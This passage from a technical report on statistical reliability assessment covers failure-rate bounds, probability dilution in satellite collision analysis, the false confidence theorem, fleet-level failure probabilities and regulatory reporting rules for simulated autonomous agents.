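Li and colleagues recommend starting with a p-box when information is scarce and the worst case is enough for the decision, as it may be for an existing structure. Designing a new structure only for the upper bound can be wasteful. If the bounds are too wide, the analyst can use the fuzzy step to check whether narrowing the ranges would help. If it would, the analyst should collect data and use a hierarchical model. When it is unclear which method fits an important decision, Li and colleagues suggest using several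 and checking whether all lead to the same decision. For a fair comparison, the methods should start from the same information, which was not the case in their example.

### Dependence between disturbances and between parameters

Both of Schöbi and Sudret's papers assume that the disturbances are independent, and Faes and colleagues say that most of the engineering literature does the same. Wide ranges for each disturbance do not make up for a wrong assumption about their dependence. Suppose an agent fails only when a severe cut-in and a severe sensor error coincide, and each has a probability of exactly one in a thousand. If they are independent, the failure rate is one per million. But they may not be, since rain might cause both, and if nothing is known about their dependence, the failure rate can be anything from zero to 1,000 per million.

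*Augmented First-Order Reliability Method for Estimating Fuzzy Failure Probabilities* (Valdebenito, Yuan and Faes, 2023) includes a slope-stability problem that, for simplicity, treats the soil's friction angle and cohesion as independent. The paper acknowledges that the two are negatively correlated, that ignoring this may overestimate the failure probability, and that estimates are very sensitive to how the dependence is modelled. An analyst with no evidence about dependence should report bounds for several plausible forms of it, or bounds that assume nothing about it.

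Dependence between parameter estimates usually makes a p-box too wide. Separate intervals form a rectangular range, and its corners may be combinations of values that the data rule out. In the earlier example, two parameters each contributed a standard error of 1 to ln P, with a correlation of −0.8, and the 95% limits on the failure rate were a factor of 3.5 either side of the estimate. Bounding the failure rate over the rectangle formed by two separate 95% intervals gives a factor of 50. Bounding it over the joint 95% confidence region, which is an ellipse, gives 4.7.

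### Parameters that can change during an episode

For an agent that acts over many time steps, "the mean lies between these limits" can have two meanings, and the resulting bounds on the failure rate can differ enormously. The mean may be one unknown constant for the whole episode, like the bias of a particular sensor, or it may change from step to step within the limits, like the average wind along a flight path.

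Suppose an aircraft controller fails only if a gust from the left above 3 is followed immediately by a gust from the right below −3. The gusts are independent and normal, with standard deviation 1 and a mean between −0.5 and 0.5. If the mean is the same for both gusts, the failure rate is between 1.4 and 1.8 per million, because a mean that makes one of these gusts more probable makes the other less probable. If the mean can change between gusts, the rate is between 0.05 and 39 per million.

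With a constant parameter, the analyst searches over θ as before and uses the same θ at every step. With a changing one, the search has to cover a value of θ for each step. If θ may also depend on the current state, the upper bound comes from working backwards through the episode:

V_t(s) = max over θ of E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s, θ].

Here V_t(s) is the highest possible probability of failure from state s at time t, and s′ is the next state. V equals 1 for a failed state and 0 for an episode that has ended safely. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower bound. Exact calculation is practical only when the agent and its surroundings have few states. Otherwise, the analyst must approximate V.

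An analyst who cannot tell from the physics whether a parameter is constant should allow it to change. The resulting bounds are valid even if the parameter is constant, although they may be too wide. Treating a changing parameter as constant is more dangerous because it can give an upper bound on the failure rate that is too low.

The level-sampling algorithm for distribution-free p-boxes always allows the disturbance distribution to differ between steps. It draws a separate level for each step and finds the worst disturbance in each interval, so it gives 0.05 to 39 per million for the two gusts even if the mean is constant. For an episode of 1,000 steps, each repetition also requires a search over 1,000 disturbances. Parametric p-boxes are therefore usually the better choice for sequential agents. Faes and colleagues mention newer p-box models for random processes, which also allow the correlation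 between time steps to be uncertain.

### Reducing the number of simulations

Schöbi and Sudret give three reasons why distribution-free bounds take so much computation: one run of the simulator can be slow, each set of levels needs its own search, and rare failures require many sets. They use two layers of surrogates. The first replaces the simulator, and the second predicts the best or worst outcome directly from the sampled levels, so it also replaces the search. Both are Gaussian processes, with new training points added where they help most. In an earlier paper, they used polynomials instead and wrote that analysts must check three sources of error: the two surrogates and the optimiser. If the outcome is monotone in every disturbance, the second surrogate is unnecessary.

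In that earlier paper, the first surrogate's training points come from an ordinary distribution inside the p-box, such as the average of its two curves, so most of the points fall where disturbances are common. For rare failures, the analyst needs more points near the failure boundary.

Valdebenito and colleagues reduce the whole problem to one first-order analysis. They give every uncertain parameter an artificial uniform distribution and treat it as another random input. They transform all the inputs to standard normal variables, find the failing point closest to the origin and replace the failure boundary there with a flat surface. The failure probability then has an explicit formula,

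P(θ) ≈ Φ(a − Σ b_i t_i(θ_i)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, t_i(θ_i) is the transformed parameter, and a and b_i come from the slope of the boundary. Finding the largest and smallest values of this formula takes no more runs. The artificial distributions serve only to build the formula and express no belief about θ. The conference abstract *Estimation of Imprecise Failure Probabilities Using an Augmented First-Order Reliability Method* (Valdebenito, Yuan and Faes, 2023) applies the same method to interval parameters.

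For the slope, the method took 12 runs of the structural model, against 2,151 for a corner search, and found the right order of magnitude. The corner search also used a first-order approximation, so the comparison gives little evidence about the error from treating the boundary as flat. Valdebenito and colleagues call their result rough and warn that it may not capture curved boundaries. An agent that can fail in several ways is even harder to handle, because the formula describes only the area around one failing point.

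The slope of ln P from the quick check gives another first-order estimate of the bounds, using only stored failures. In the exponential example, the estimated bounds for a 10% range are 0.25 and 4.0 per million, close to the exact 0.22 and 3.5. The estimate is unreliable for wide ranges. For a mean between m/2 and 2m, it gives an upper bound of one failure per episode, while the exact bound is one per thousand episodes.

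### Bounds too wide to decide anything

Li and colleagues' p-box bounds span almost three orders of magnitude, which they consider too wide to be meaningful. They also object that a p-box gives only a coarse description of what is unknown. The bounds widen as the number of uncertain parameters grows, because the upper bound assumes that all of them take their worst values together. If ten parameters can each change ln P by up to 0.5 in either direction, the bounds are a factor of 148 above and below the central estimate. If the parameters were independent and uniform within their ranges, 95% of the failure rates would lie within a factor of 6 of that estimate.

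Defenders of p-boxes reply that the narrower range comes from assumptions for which the analyst has no evidence. This is Ferson's objection, and Faes and colleagues also raise it against hierarchical models. If the analyst has evidence that the parameters are independent, or that extreme values are improbable, the analyst should include it. A p-box can also include partial knowledge, such as limits on the mean and standard deviation together with a restricted family of distributions.

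Wide bounds can still be enough for a decision. In the exponential example with a mean within 10%, an agent that must stay below 10 failures per million passes at every θ in the range. With a limit of 3 per million, the bounds don't settle whether the agent passes. It would pass if the analyst could show that the mean is at most 8.6% above m instead of 10%, with no change to the lower end of the range.

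*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) generalizes this reasoning by calculating the value of further research under every distribution the evidence allows. With the limit of 10 per million, learning more about the mean has no value under any of these distributions. With the limit of 3 per million, the value depends on how much probability the distribution puts in the top part of the range, so the result is an interval.

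Bounds can also shrink as data arrive if the analyst puts the range on the prior instead of on θ. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by using intervals for the parameters of its priors and computing lower and upper curves for the posterior. In the exponential example, the three priors compared earlier give predictive failure rates from 16 to 46 per million with 20 logged events, and from 1.08 to 1.11 per million with 1,000. An analyst who doesn't trust any single prior can report that interval, provided the priors tried span what the analyst actually knew before seeing the data.

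## When a wider posterior makes the agent look safer

Averaging over the posterior usually raises the estimated rate of rare failures, so a short log makes an agent look more dangerous. But if the agent fails only when an unknown quantity lies in a narrow range, a wide enough posterior puts almost all of its probability outside that range. The averaged failure rate then falls as the analyst knows less. Satellite engineers call this probability dilution.

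### A narrow range of failure

Suppose a sensor measures how far apart two vehicles will pass, with positive and negative distances for the two sides. The estimated distance is 1, and the vehicles collide if the true distance is within 0.01 of zero. The sensor's error is Gaussian with standard deviation s. With a flat prior, the posterior for the true distance is then Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation s. The averaged probability of a collision is roughly the width of the collision range times the height of the posterior there:

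P̄ ≈ 0.02 · φ(1/s)/s,

where φ is the standard normal density.

| Standard deviation of the sensor, s | Averaged probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.00008 |

The worst sensor gives the lowest estimated risk. As s grows, zero becomes less extreme under the posterior, which raises the probability, but the posterior also flattens, which lowers it. Once s exceeds the estimated distance, the flattening has the larger effect and the probability falls.

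The arithmetic is correct, but the low values at the top and bottom of the table have different causes. With s = 0.3, the reading is good evidence that the vehicles will miss each other. With s = 100, a reading of 1 would be almost as likely if the true distance were 50, so the reading gives very little information about the distance. The probability is low in that case because a flat prior assigns little probability to near-zero distances.

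A flight controller might oscillate only if the main frequency of the gusts at an airport falls in a narrow band. An analyst who knows almost nothing about that frequency will then calculate a low risk.

### Telling dilution from tail failures

In the exponential example, the failure rate keeps rising with the mean severity, so a wider posterior puts more probability where failures are common. The averaged rate therefore keeps rising as the log gets shorter, as in the section on averaging.

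Dilution requires P(θ) to fall back to a low value on every side of the dangerous region, and it is severe only if the posterior is much wider than that region. It is weak for the earlier agent that fails only at severities between m and 1.1m. When the logged severities average m, that agent's averaged failure rate is 3.5% for a very long log, 3.4% for 20 events and 2.8% for two. Severity varies between episodes, so the failure rate changes little over a wide range of mean severities. The flight controller is more susceptible to dilution because its failures depend on a quantity that stays fixed.

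With several parameters, the shape of P(θ) is hard to see, but the failures from the one-loop simulation reveal which way the average is moving. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian in k parameters, and the analyst multiplies its width by a factor c while keeping its centre fixed. Differentiating the average gives

d ln P̄ / d ln c = E[r² | failure] − k,

where r is the distance of θ from the centre, measured in posterior standard deviations. The analyst averages r² over the values of θ that produced failures. If the result is below k, widening the posterior lowers the failure rate. For the two vehicles, r² is about 1/s², which is 0.01 at s = 10 and so well below 1. In the exponential example with 100 events, treating ln θ as normal, r² averages about 2.4, so widening raises the rate.

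### Satellites on a collision course

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) studies dilution in satellite operations, where it occurs routinely. A conjunction is a predicted close pass between two satellites, or between a satellite and a piece of debris. Operators estimate both orbits from noisy tracking data and calculate a probability of collision to decide whether to move the satellite. Given the true orbits, the objects either collide or miss, so the conditional failure rate is 0 or 1. Its average over the posterior is the probability of collision.

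The standard calculation looks at the plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion. Let R be their combined radius and S the standard deviation of the position error in each direction in that plane. The calculated probability is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, and even then it is only

1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)).

If S is ten times R, the calculated probability of collision is at most 0.5%, so the operator will always calculate at least a 99.5% probability of safety, even for two objects that are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say that ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are metres across while position errors are usually hundreds of metres.

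Operators know these probabilities tend to be low, so they compensate with a low alarm threshold. NASA's conjunction team treated anything above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often the computed probability for an impending head-on collision would exceed that threshold, given the random errors in the tracking data. For a threshold T and a position error S much larger than the combined radius R, the chance is 1 − 2TS²/R², or zero if that is negative. It is 91.2% when S is ten times R and 64.8% when S is twenty times R. The alarm can never sound when S is more than about 34 times R, which is about 170 metres for two objects with a combined radius of five metres.

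Balch and colleagues trace the problem to treating a lack of knowledge as if it were variability in the world. If a faulty thruster pushed a satellite off a collision course at random, a larger random push really would make a collision less probable. Tracking the satellite with a worse radar adds uncertainty about its path but doesn't change the path, so it doesn't make a collision any less likely.

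### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that satellites are one case of a general defect, which they call false confidence. Their theorem concerns any posterior with a density f(θ | x) whose maximum is finite for almost all data x, whatever the true parameter. For every true value θ₀, and every α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ₀ and satisfies

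Pr(posterior probability of A ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p,

where Pr refers to repeated data generated under θ₀. In other words, there is always a false claim that the posterior will almost certainly rate as almost certain.

The proof is short:

1. The height of the posterior's peak varies with the data. Choose a height η that the peak stays below with probability at least p.
2. Draw a small region B around θ₀ with volume α/η. Whenever the peak is below η, the posterior probability of B is at most η · α/η = α.
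3. Let A be everything outside B. The claim that θ lies in A is false, yet it gets a posterior probability of at least 1 − α whenever the peak is below η.

More data raises the peak of the posterior density, so B has to be smaller, but a suitable B always exists. In the exponential example with 100 events, the posterior density of the mean severity peaks at about 4/m. In at least 98% of logs, the posterior therefore assigns at least 95% probability to the false claim that the mean differs from its actual value by more than half a percent. No decision about the agent depends on that claim.

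### A guaranteed error rate

The remedy Balch and colleagues propose is a requirement that they take from earlier work by Martin and Liu. A method may give a false claim a belief of 1 − α or more with probability at most α:

Pr(belief in A ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α, for every α and every A that does not contain θ₀.

No ordinary posterior with a bounded density can meet this requirement, because the probabilities it gives to a claim and its opposite must add up to 1. Even when the data are poor, a low probability of collision means a high probability of safety. To meet the requirement, a method must be able to give little belief to both collision and safety.

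Confidence regions meet it if the analyst reads them strictly, assigning 95% belief to any claim that is true throughout a 95% region and no belief to any other claim. For satellites, the operator draws an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position and moves the satellite if the two ellipsoids come closer than the objects' combined radius. If the position errors are Gaussian with the stated covariance and no bias, using ellipsoids of four standard deviations would mean that at most 0.227% of conjunctions end in a collision over the long run.

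For the two vehicles, a 95% interval excludes a collision only with the s = 0.3 sensor. With the other three sensors, the interval contains zero, so the analyst cannot declare the encounter safe.

### Confidence distributions as an alternative

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the Bayesian calculation is misleading here but deny that all probability distributions for an unknown quantity are misleading. They recommend a confidence distribution, which resembles a posterior but has confidence limits as its percentiles. For example, its 95th percentile lies above the true value in 95% of datasets.

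They simplify the satellite problem to one noisy measurement of each of two coordinates, with error variance σ² and flat priors. Even in this simple case, the Bayesian answer puts the objects too far apart. Noise adds 2σ² on average to the squared distance between the measured positions, and the posterior adds another 2σ² when it should subtract the first. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes that the flat-prior posterior for the coordinates is a confidence distribution. The error appears only when the analyst converts the coordinates into a distance.

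Cunen and colleagues avoid this by deriving the confidence distribution for the distance directly. They simulated 100,000 datasets at each noise level for two satellites that would just collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. The Bayesian probability of a miss rose with the noise. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of datasets at every noise level. For a measured distance of 5 and σ = 2.5, the confidence in a collision is 22%, compared with a Bayesian probability of about 5%.

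In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2021), Martin, Balch and Ferson reply that the guarantee covers only one-sided claims, such as "the distance is more than 2". If the true distance is 2, the claim that it is either below 1.5 or above 2.5 is false, yet the confidence distribution tends to give it high confidence. They would give a claim only the confidence level of the widest central confidence interval that fits inside it. However, they concede that a satellite operator needs only a one-sided claim, so the two sides have no practical disagreement about that decision.

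### The cost of more alarms

Practitioners object mainly to the burden of the remedy. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, writing from NASA's conjunction programme, accept in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that a diluted probability does not show that a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but nobody has checked where they are. Their decision table classifies such cases as "No Conclusion".

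They still recommend leaving the satellite where it is. Manoeuvres interrupt the mission and can go wrong, and about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, so operators already accept most of the risk. Across about 11,000 past conjunctions of twelve NASA spacecraft, the usual threshold of one in 10,000 would have triggered 48 manoeuvres two days ahead, while a rule based on 95% ellipses would have triggered 364. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, found a larger gap with ellipsoids of three standard deviations. One day ahead, each satellite at 600 to 800 kilometres had about one alarm per year under the ordinary rule and 78 under the ellipsoid rule.

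Later work from the same group supports much of the original criticism. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, reports that the usual threshold would on average detect 71% of direct hits for one NASA satellite, 70% for another and only 39% for a third. They also point out that the calculated probability depends on a flat prior over the miss distance in each direction. The probability is a long-run frequency only if actual miss distances follow that prior, and using an unbounded flat prior amounts to being certain in advance that the objects will miss.

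Morris and colleagues consider testing the hypothesis of a direct hit instead, and moving the satellite unless the test rejects it. At a significance level of one in 10,000, this would catch 99.99% of direct hits but require about eight times as many manoeuvres. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) uses a large set of real conjunctions to evaluate a related test, in which the hypothesis to reject is that the miss distance is small.

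The cost argument is weaker for an agent awaiting approval. A satellite operator has a few days to decide and normally does nothing, whereas a developer can usually record more data before deployment, and the regulator can refuse approval until the data are good enough.

### What the theorem means for an averaged failure rate

The theorem proves that some false claim gets high belief, but not that posterior averages of failure rates are generally too low. The false claim may be as irrelevant as the one about half a percent in the exponential example. Balch and colleagues say that analysts must check case by case whether the affected claims matter.

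For tail failures with one parameter, the relevant claim is usually one-sided. In the exponential example, "the failure rate is below 13 per million" is equivalent to "the mean severity is below some value". False confidence does not affect this claim when the prior is proportional to 1/θ, because the posterior limits are then exact confidence limits. The 97.5% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore too low in exactly 2.5% of logs.

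When the disturbance model has several uncertain parameters, even a one-sided claim about the failure rate can be biased. In the satellite example, the claim is one-sided and concerns only the distance, but the flat prior on two coordinates still biases it. Cunen and colleagues warn of this bias whenever the quantity of interest is a nonlinear function of parameters with vague priors, and a failure rate is nearly always such a function. The analyst can check for it by simulating logs from known parameters and counting how often the posterior's upper limit falls below the true rate.

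Where dilution occurs, the averaged rate can still be a correct forecast. Suppose true distances are spread evenly over a very wide range, and the analyst collects every encounter in which the poorest sensor read 1. About 8 in 100,000 of them will end in a collision, as the average predicts, but the analyst will have rated even those encounters 99.99% safe beforehand. An insurer pricing thousands of encounters could use the average, but someone deciding whether a particular encounter is safe should not treat it as evidence of safety.

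### Narrowing and widening the posterior

A simple test for dilution is to recompute the averaged failure rate with the posterior made narrower and wider:

1. Put the parameters on a scale without limits, such as the logarithm of a mean or standard deviation.
2. Move every posterior draw towards or away from the centre by the same factor c. Values of c from 0.01 to 3 cover most cases.
3. Recompute the average for each c, reweighting the stored failures where the weights allow it and simulating again where they do not.
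4. If the average peaks at some c below 1 and has fallen by c = 1, report the peak next to the ordinary average.

For the two vehicles with s = 100, the peak is at c = 0.01, where the probability is 0.005, about 60 times the original value. With s = 0.3, the peak is at c = 3.3, beyond the posterior's actual width. The low probability then reflects good evidence, and the analyst can report it unchanged unless they have reason to think the posterior is too narrow. For tail failures, the curve keeps rising, and the analyst can use the ordinary average. An agent can have both kinds of failure, and a rising total can hide dilution in one of them, so it is safer to run the test separately for each kind.

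Satellite operators already use a version of this test. Hejduk and colleagues describe a 2005 method by Alfano that shrinks the position uncertainty until the collision probability peaks. In one archived conjunction, the probability rose from 0.7 in a million to 460 in a million, above the usual limit of 100 in a million. In another, the peak was 4.6 in a million, so dilution made no difference to the decision. Satcat's *pc dilution*, which documents a service using this method, recommends a manoeuvre if the peak exceeds the limit. Otherwise, it recommends no manoeuvre unless new tracking data arrive. In Hejduk and Snow's data, the method added about one alarm per satellite per year at 600 to 800 kilometres, far fewer than the ellipsoids did.

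The peak probability is not an upper bound on the risk, because the test keeps the centre of the posterior fixed. Hejduk and colleagues warn that new data would move the centre as well as narrow the posterior. Suppose two satellites are heading for a direct hit and the position error is 50 times their combined radius. The ordinary probability never reaches the threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, and the peak reaches it in only about 15% of cases. In the rest, the estimated distance is so large that no amount of narrowing the posterior would bring the probability up to the threshold.

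An analyst who needs a guaranteed error rate should therefore search a joint confidence region for the highest P(θ), as in the section on bounds. For the two vehicles with s = 100, the 95% interval contains zero, so the upper bound on the collision probability is 1, and only a better sensor can lower it.

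## Reporting the rate and judging a reported one

With 100 logged events, the exponential example gives the agent a plug-in failure rate of 1 per million episodes, a predictive rate of 2.4 and a 95th percentile of 9. If a regulator sets the limit at 3 per million, the agent passes on the plug-in estimate and the predictive rate but fails on the 95th percentile. A developer who sees all three figures before choosing which to report can often pick one that passes, so the developer and the regulator should agree on the choice in advance.

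### Matching the summary to the decision

The predictive rate suits decisions whose costs grow in proportion to the number of failures, such as setting an insurance premium. The expected number of failures in T episodes is T times the predictive rate, however wide the posterior is. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) derives this for any system that faces a series of separate demands. In the exponential example, an insurer who used the plug-in estimate would budget for 1 failure per million episodes but should expect to pay for 2.4.

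An acceptance decision depends on the upper end of the distribution, which the analyst can report as either an upper percentile or the probability that the rate exceeds the limit. Both lead to the same decision, because the 95th percentile is below a limit exactly when the probability of exceeding that limit is below 5%. The example agent passes with a limit of 10 per million, since the probability of exceeding it is 4%. It fails with a limit of 3 per million, because that probability rises to 22%, even though the predictive rate of 2.4 per million is below the limit. A percentile is more useful to readers who have different limits.

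A written requirement may not specify which summary it means. Strigini and Wright point out that "a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000" could limit the mean or the probability that the true value is higher. The two readings can require very different amounts of data. To meet a limit of 3 per million on the predictive rate, the example agent needs about 80 logged events, assuming their average stays at m. To show with 95% probability that the true rate is below 3 per million, it needs about 410.

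An analyst who cannot defend a prior should report bounds and the range of parameters behind them, such as 0.22 to 3.5 per million for a mean severity within 10% of m. The report should also include any peak rate that the dilution test finds, but not the midpoint of the bounds, because readers would mistake it for a best estimate.

### A model statement

For the exponential example, a complete statement could read as follows:

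> We estimate that the agent fails in 2.4 of every million episodes, averaged over the plausible values of the mean cut-in severity. At the best-fitting value, the rate is 1 per million. Under our model, the true rate has a 90% probability of lying between 0.1 and 9 per million and a 4% probability of exceeding the limit of 10 per million. We fitted the mean severity to 100 independent cut-ins, using a prior proportional to one over the mean. We simulated 1,850 episodes, which leaves a standard error of about 10% in each rate. This error would move all the rates up or down together. More simulation would reduce it but would hardly narrow the 90% interval. The agent fails when a cut-in reaches 13.8 times the average severity, which is far beyond anything in our log. We assume that severities follow an exponential distribution up to that point. A generalised Pareto distribution that our data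 cannot rule out gives 92 failures per million. Our figures do not cover errors in the simulator, or traffic that differs from the traffic we recorded.

The statement gives the plug-in estimate next to the predictive rate because the gap between them shows how much the short log affects the estimated rate. It reports simulation error separately from the interval so readers can tell which part of the uncertainty more computing would remove. It states the prior because the predictive rate depends on it.

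The alternative distribution is the most important item to report, because a reader who sees only the interval of 0.1 to 9 would not guess that another reasonable model gives a rate ten times the interval's upper end.

### Doubt about the model

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple way to include such doubt in the rate. Suppose an assessor has probability p_L that the failure rate is at most a claimed bound q_L, and is sure that it is no higher than q_H even if the claim is wrong. The expected failure rate is then at most

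p_L q_L + (1 − p_L) q_H.

In their example, the claimed bound is one in a billion, the assessor is 99% confident in it, and the failure rate is at most one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The expected failure rate is then at most about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed bound. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so a stronger claim held with the same confidence would barely change the result.

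In the exponential example, giving the generalised Pareto alternative a probability of only 10% raises the averaged rate from 2.4 to about 11 per million, above the limit of 10.

Accident-free operation gradually reduces this doubt. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% confident in a bound of one in 100,000. In the worst case, the assessor needs 1,000 accident-free demands to believe that the expected rate is at most one in 10,000. They recommend monitoring new systems and first deploying them in small numbers, which regulators and industry often already require.

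### From one episode to a fleet

The predictive rate describes only the next episode. Over many episodes, a fleet's failures are correlated because every episode shares the same unknown θ, as in the section on averaging.

The correlation appears when we update the estimate after a real episode. If the next episode fails, the predictive rate for the one after it rises from 2.4 to 10.6 per million, because the failure is evidence that θ is high. A million real episodes without a failure would instead lower the rate to about 0.56 per million.

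To find the chance that a fleet completes T episodes without a failure, the analyst must calculate the chance for each θ and then average:

Pr(no failure in T episodes) = E[(1 − P(θ))ᵀ | D].

Averaging the failure rate before raising 1 − P̄ to the power T gives a different answer. The table compares the two calculations for 100 logged events.

| Episodes | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure if the mean rate is taken as certain | Chance of at least one failure with θ uncertain |
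|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 21% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 91% | 61% |
| 10,000,000 | 24 | practically 100% | 95% |

Both calculations give the same expected number of failures, but uncertainty about θ makes both no failures and many failures more probable. In a million episodes, the chance of ten or more failures is about 5% when this uncertainty is included and about 0.02% when the mean rate is taken as certain. An operator who relied on the smaller figure when deciding how many failures the company could survive would badly underestimate the risk.

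For a fleet, the model statement should therefore also include the planned number of episodes, the probability of at least one failure and the probability of an intolerable number of failures. The analyst can calculate both probabilities from the stored estimates of P(θ) without running more simulations.

### When uncertainty raises the chance of survival

Strigini and Wright study systems for which even one failure would be a catastrophe, such as the protection system of a nuclear reactor. They write Q for the unknown probability of failure per demand and q* for its mean. For every distribution of Q with that mean, the probability of surviving t demands satisfies

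(1 − q*)ᵗ ≤ Pr(survival) ≤ 1 − q*.

The lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality, because (1 − q)ᵗ is convex in q. It holds with equality when Q is certain to equal its mean. The upper bound holds with equality when Q is 1 with probability q* and 0 otherwise, so that the system fails either on every demand or on none.

Treating the mean failure probability as certain therefore underestimates the probability of survival, and the error can be very large. A system known to have a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand survives 1,000 demands with probability 0.905. If another system has a 1% chance of being almost useless and is otherwise almost perfect, its mean failure probability is about one in 100, but it survives the same 1,000 demands with probability close to 0.99.

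They also prove that a broader distribution with the same mean always gives a better chance of surviving more than one demand. "Broader" here means moving two separate portions of the probability apart, with the lighter portion moving further so that the mean stays the same. A larger variance alone is not enough, since two distributions with the same mean and variance can give different chances of survival.

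The two agents from the section on averaging show the size of this effect. Both have a predictive rate of 27 per million, but one has a very long log and the other has only 20 events. Over 100,000 episodes, the chance of at least one failure is 94% for the agent with the long log and 31% for the agent with 20 events.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem compares distributions with the same mean failure rate, but in the exponential example a shorter log raises the mean as well as widening the distribution. Over 100,000 episodes, the chance of at least one failure is 10% if the mean severity is known to be exactly m, 17% if it is estimated from 100 logged events, and 31% if it is estimated from 20. Over a million episodes, the figures are 63%, 61% and 59%. Uncertainty about θ therefore greatly increases the estimated chance of failure over a short period of operation and slightly reduces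 it over a long one.

The plug-in estimate does not have the same guarantee as the mean. Treating the plug-in estimate as certain gives a 10% chance of failure over 100,000 episodes instead of 17%. Strigini and Wright show that using the average value of each parameter is safely pessimistic if the failure probability is a concave function of the parameters (one that curves downward). Their result does not apply to the exponential example, because the failure rate exp(−bλ) curves upward in λ.

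The guarantee covers only the chance of having no failures. Treating the mean as certain gives no general upper or lower bound on the chance of a particular number of failures, which is why it could understate the chance of ten or more failures so badly in the fleet example.

### Two safeguards that must both fail

Shared uncertainty has the opposite effect on redundant systems. Suppose a car has two safeguards, and each fails when its own disturbance exceeds b. The two disturbances are independent given θ, but both follow the exponential distribution with the same unknown mean. The car crashes only if both safeguards fail, so the conditional probability of a crash is P(θ)², and its average is

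E[P(θ)²] = (1 + 2 × 13.8/n)⁻ⁿ.

With 100 events and the unrounded multiplier 13.8155, the average of the squared crash rate is about 25 crashes per trillion episodes. Squaring the predictive rate instead gives 5.8 per trillion, which is too low by a factor of 4.4, and squaring the plug-in estimate gives 1 per trillion. With 20 events, the average of the squared rate is 39 times the square of the predictive rate.

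The average of P(θ)² exceeds the square of the average of P(θ) by the variance of P(θ). If θ is high, both safeguards are weak, and multiplying their average rates does not account for this. The multiplication would be correct if each safeguard had its own parameter, estimated from separate data, and nothing linked the two.

When a system fails only if both of its components fail, Strigini and Wright find that the pessimistic bound holds in general only if the system's chance of survival cannot exceed about 0.6. That is too low for any safety-critical system, so the bound is of little use for redundant designs. The bound can also fail to hold when the system needs both components to work, if the uncertainties about them are correlated.

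An analyst can avoid the error by simulating both safeguards with the same draw of θ. Averaging each safeguard's failure rate separately loses the correlation, and the analyst cannot recover it from the two averages.

### Dilemmas for whoever approves the system

A regulator who follows the theorem may have to prefer the less predictable of two systems. Strigini and Wright describe a system with an acceptable mean failure rate and an acceptable lifetime accident probability, which is lower than that of a more predictable alternative. But there is a 1% chance that its true accident probability is 50 times the accepted target. They expect many regulators to reject it. If an accident happened, investigators might find that the system had been very dangerous all along, and they would blame the people who approved it.

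Such a refusal may sometimes be justified. A wide distribution may mean that nobody trusts the distribution itself, as with a new design that could behave in unexpected ways. Waiting may also be worthwhile if a little testing could narrow the distribution.

Choosing a distribution cautiously can also make the prediction optimistic. Strigini and Wright criticise a handbook for nuclear risk assessment that recommends a larger variance to be conservative. If the mean stays the same, a larger variance usually lowers the predicted chance of at least one failure. Similarly, once a developer and a regulator have agreed on a mean failure rate, an expert who is overconfident about that rate errs on the safe side. This does not apply to overconfidence about θ, because widening the distribution of θ usually raises the mean rate of rare failures.

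People tend to dislike unpredictability for its own sake. In experiments by Strigini and Wright and their colleagues, participants chose between games of chance or between medicines, all with uncertain risks. They responded correctly to differences in average risk, but they often chose the option with the narrower risk distribution even when it gave them a lower chance of winning. Reporting the survival probability next to the interval makes this mistake less likely.

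### What regulators ask for

Nuclear regulation in the United States has long used the mean. Strigini and Wright quote 2009 guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that specifies the mean for most regulatory applications and defines it as the arithmetic mean of the distribution obtained by propagating the uncertainty in the input parameters. This is the predictive rate, so a plug-in estimate would not comply. Because a reactor has many redundant safeguards, the analyst must also give each shared parameter the same value for every safeguard that depends on it when propagating the uncertainty.

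The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, ask for more detail about simulation. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a manufacturer that uses virtual testing must:

1. Document the data behind the simulation models and the procedure used to fit their parameters.
2. Use sensitivity analysis to identify the parameters that affect the results most.
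3. Describe critical parameters that it cannot determine exactly by a distribution or confidence intervals.
4. Quantify the uncertainty from modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different models.
5. Propagate all of these uncertainties to the simulation results, and add safety margins that depend on how large the resulting uncertainty is.

The manufacturer must also aim to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. These rules cover most of what the model statement contains, including the comparison with another distribution. They do not prescribe a mean or an upper percentile, or give a formula for the safety margin, so two manufacturers could both comply and report results that are not comparable. A March 2026 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, adds rules for automated valet parking and changes the annex that contains these requirements, so manufacturers should use the amended version.

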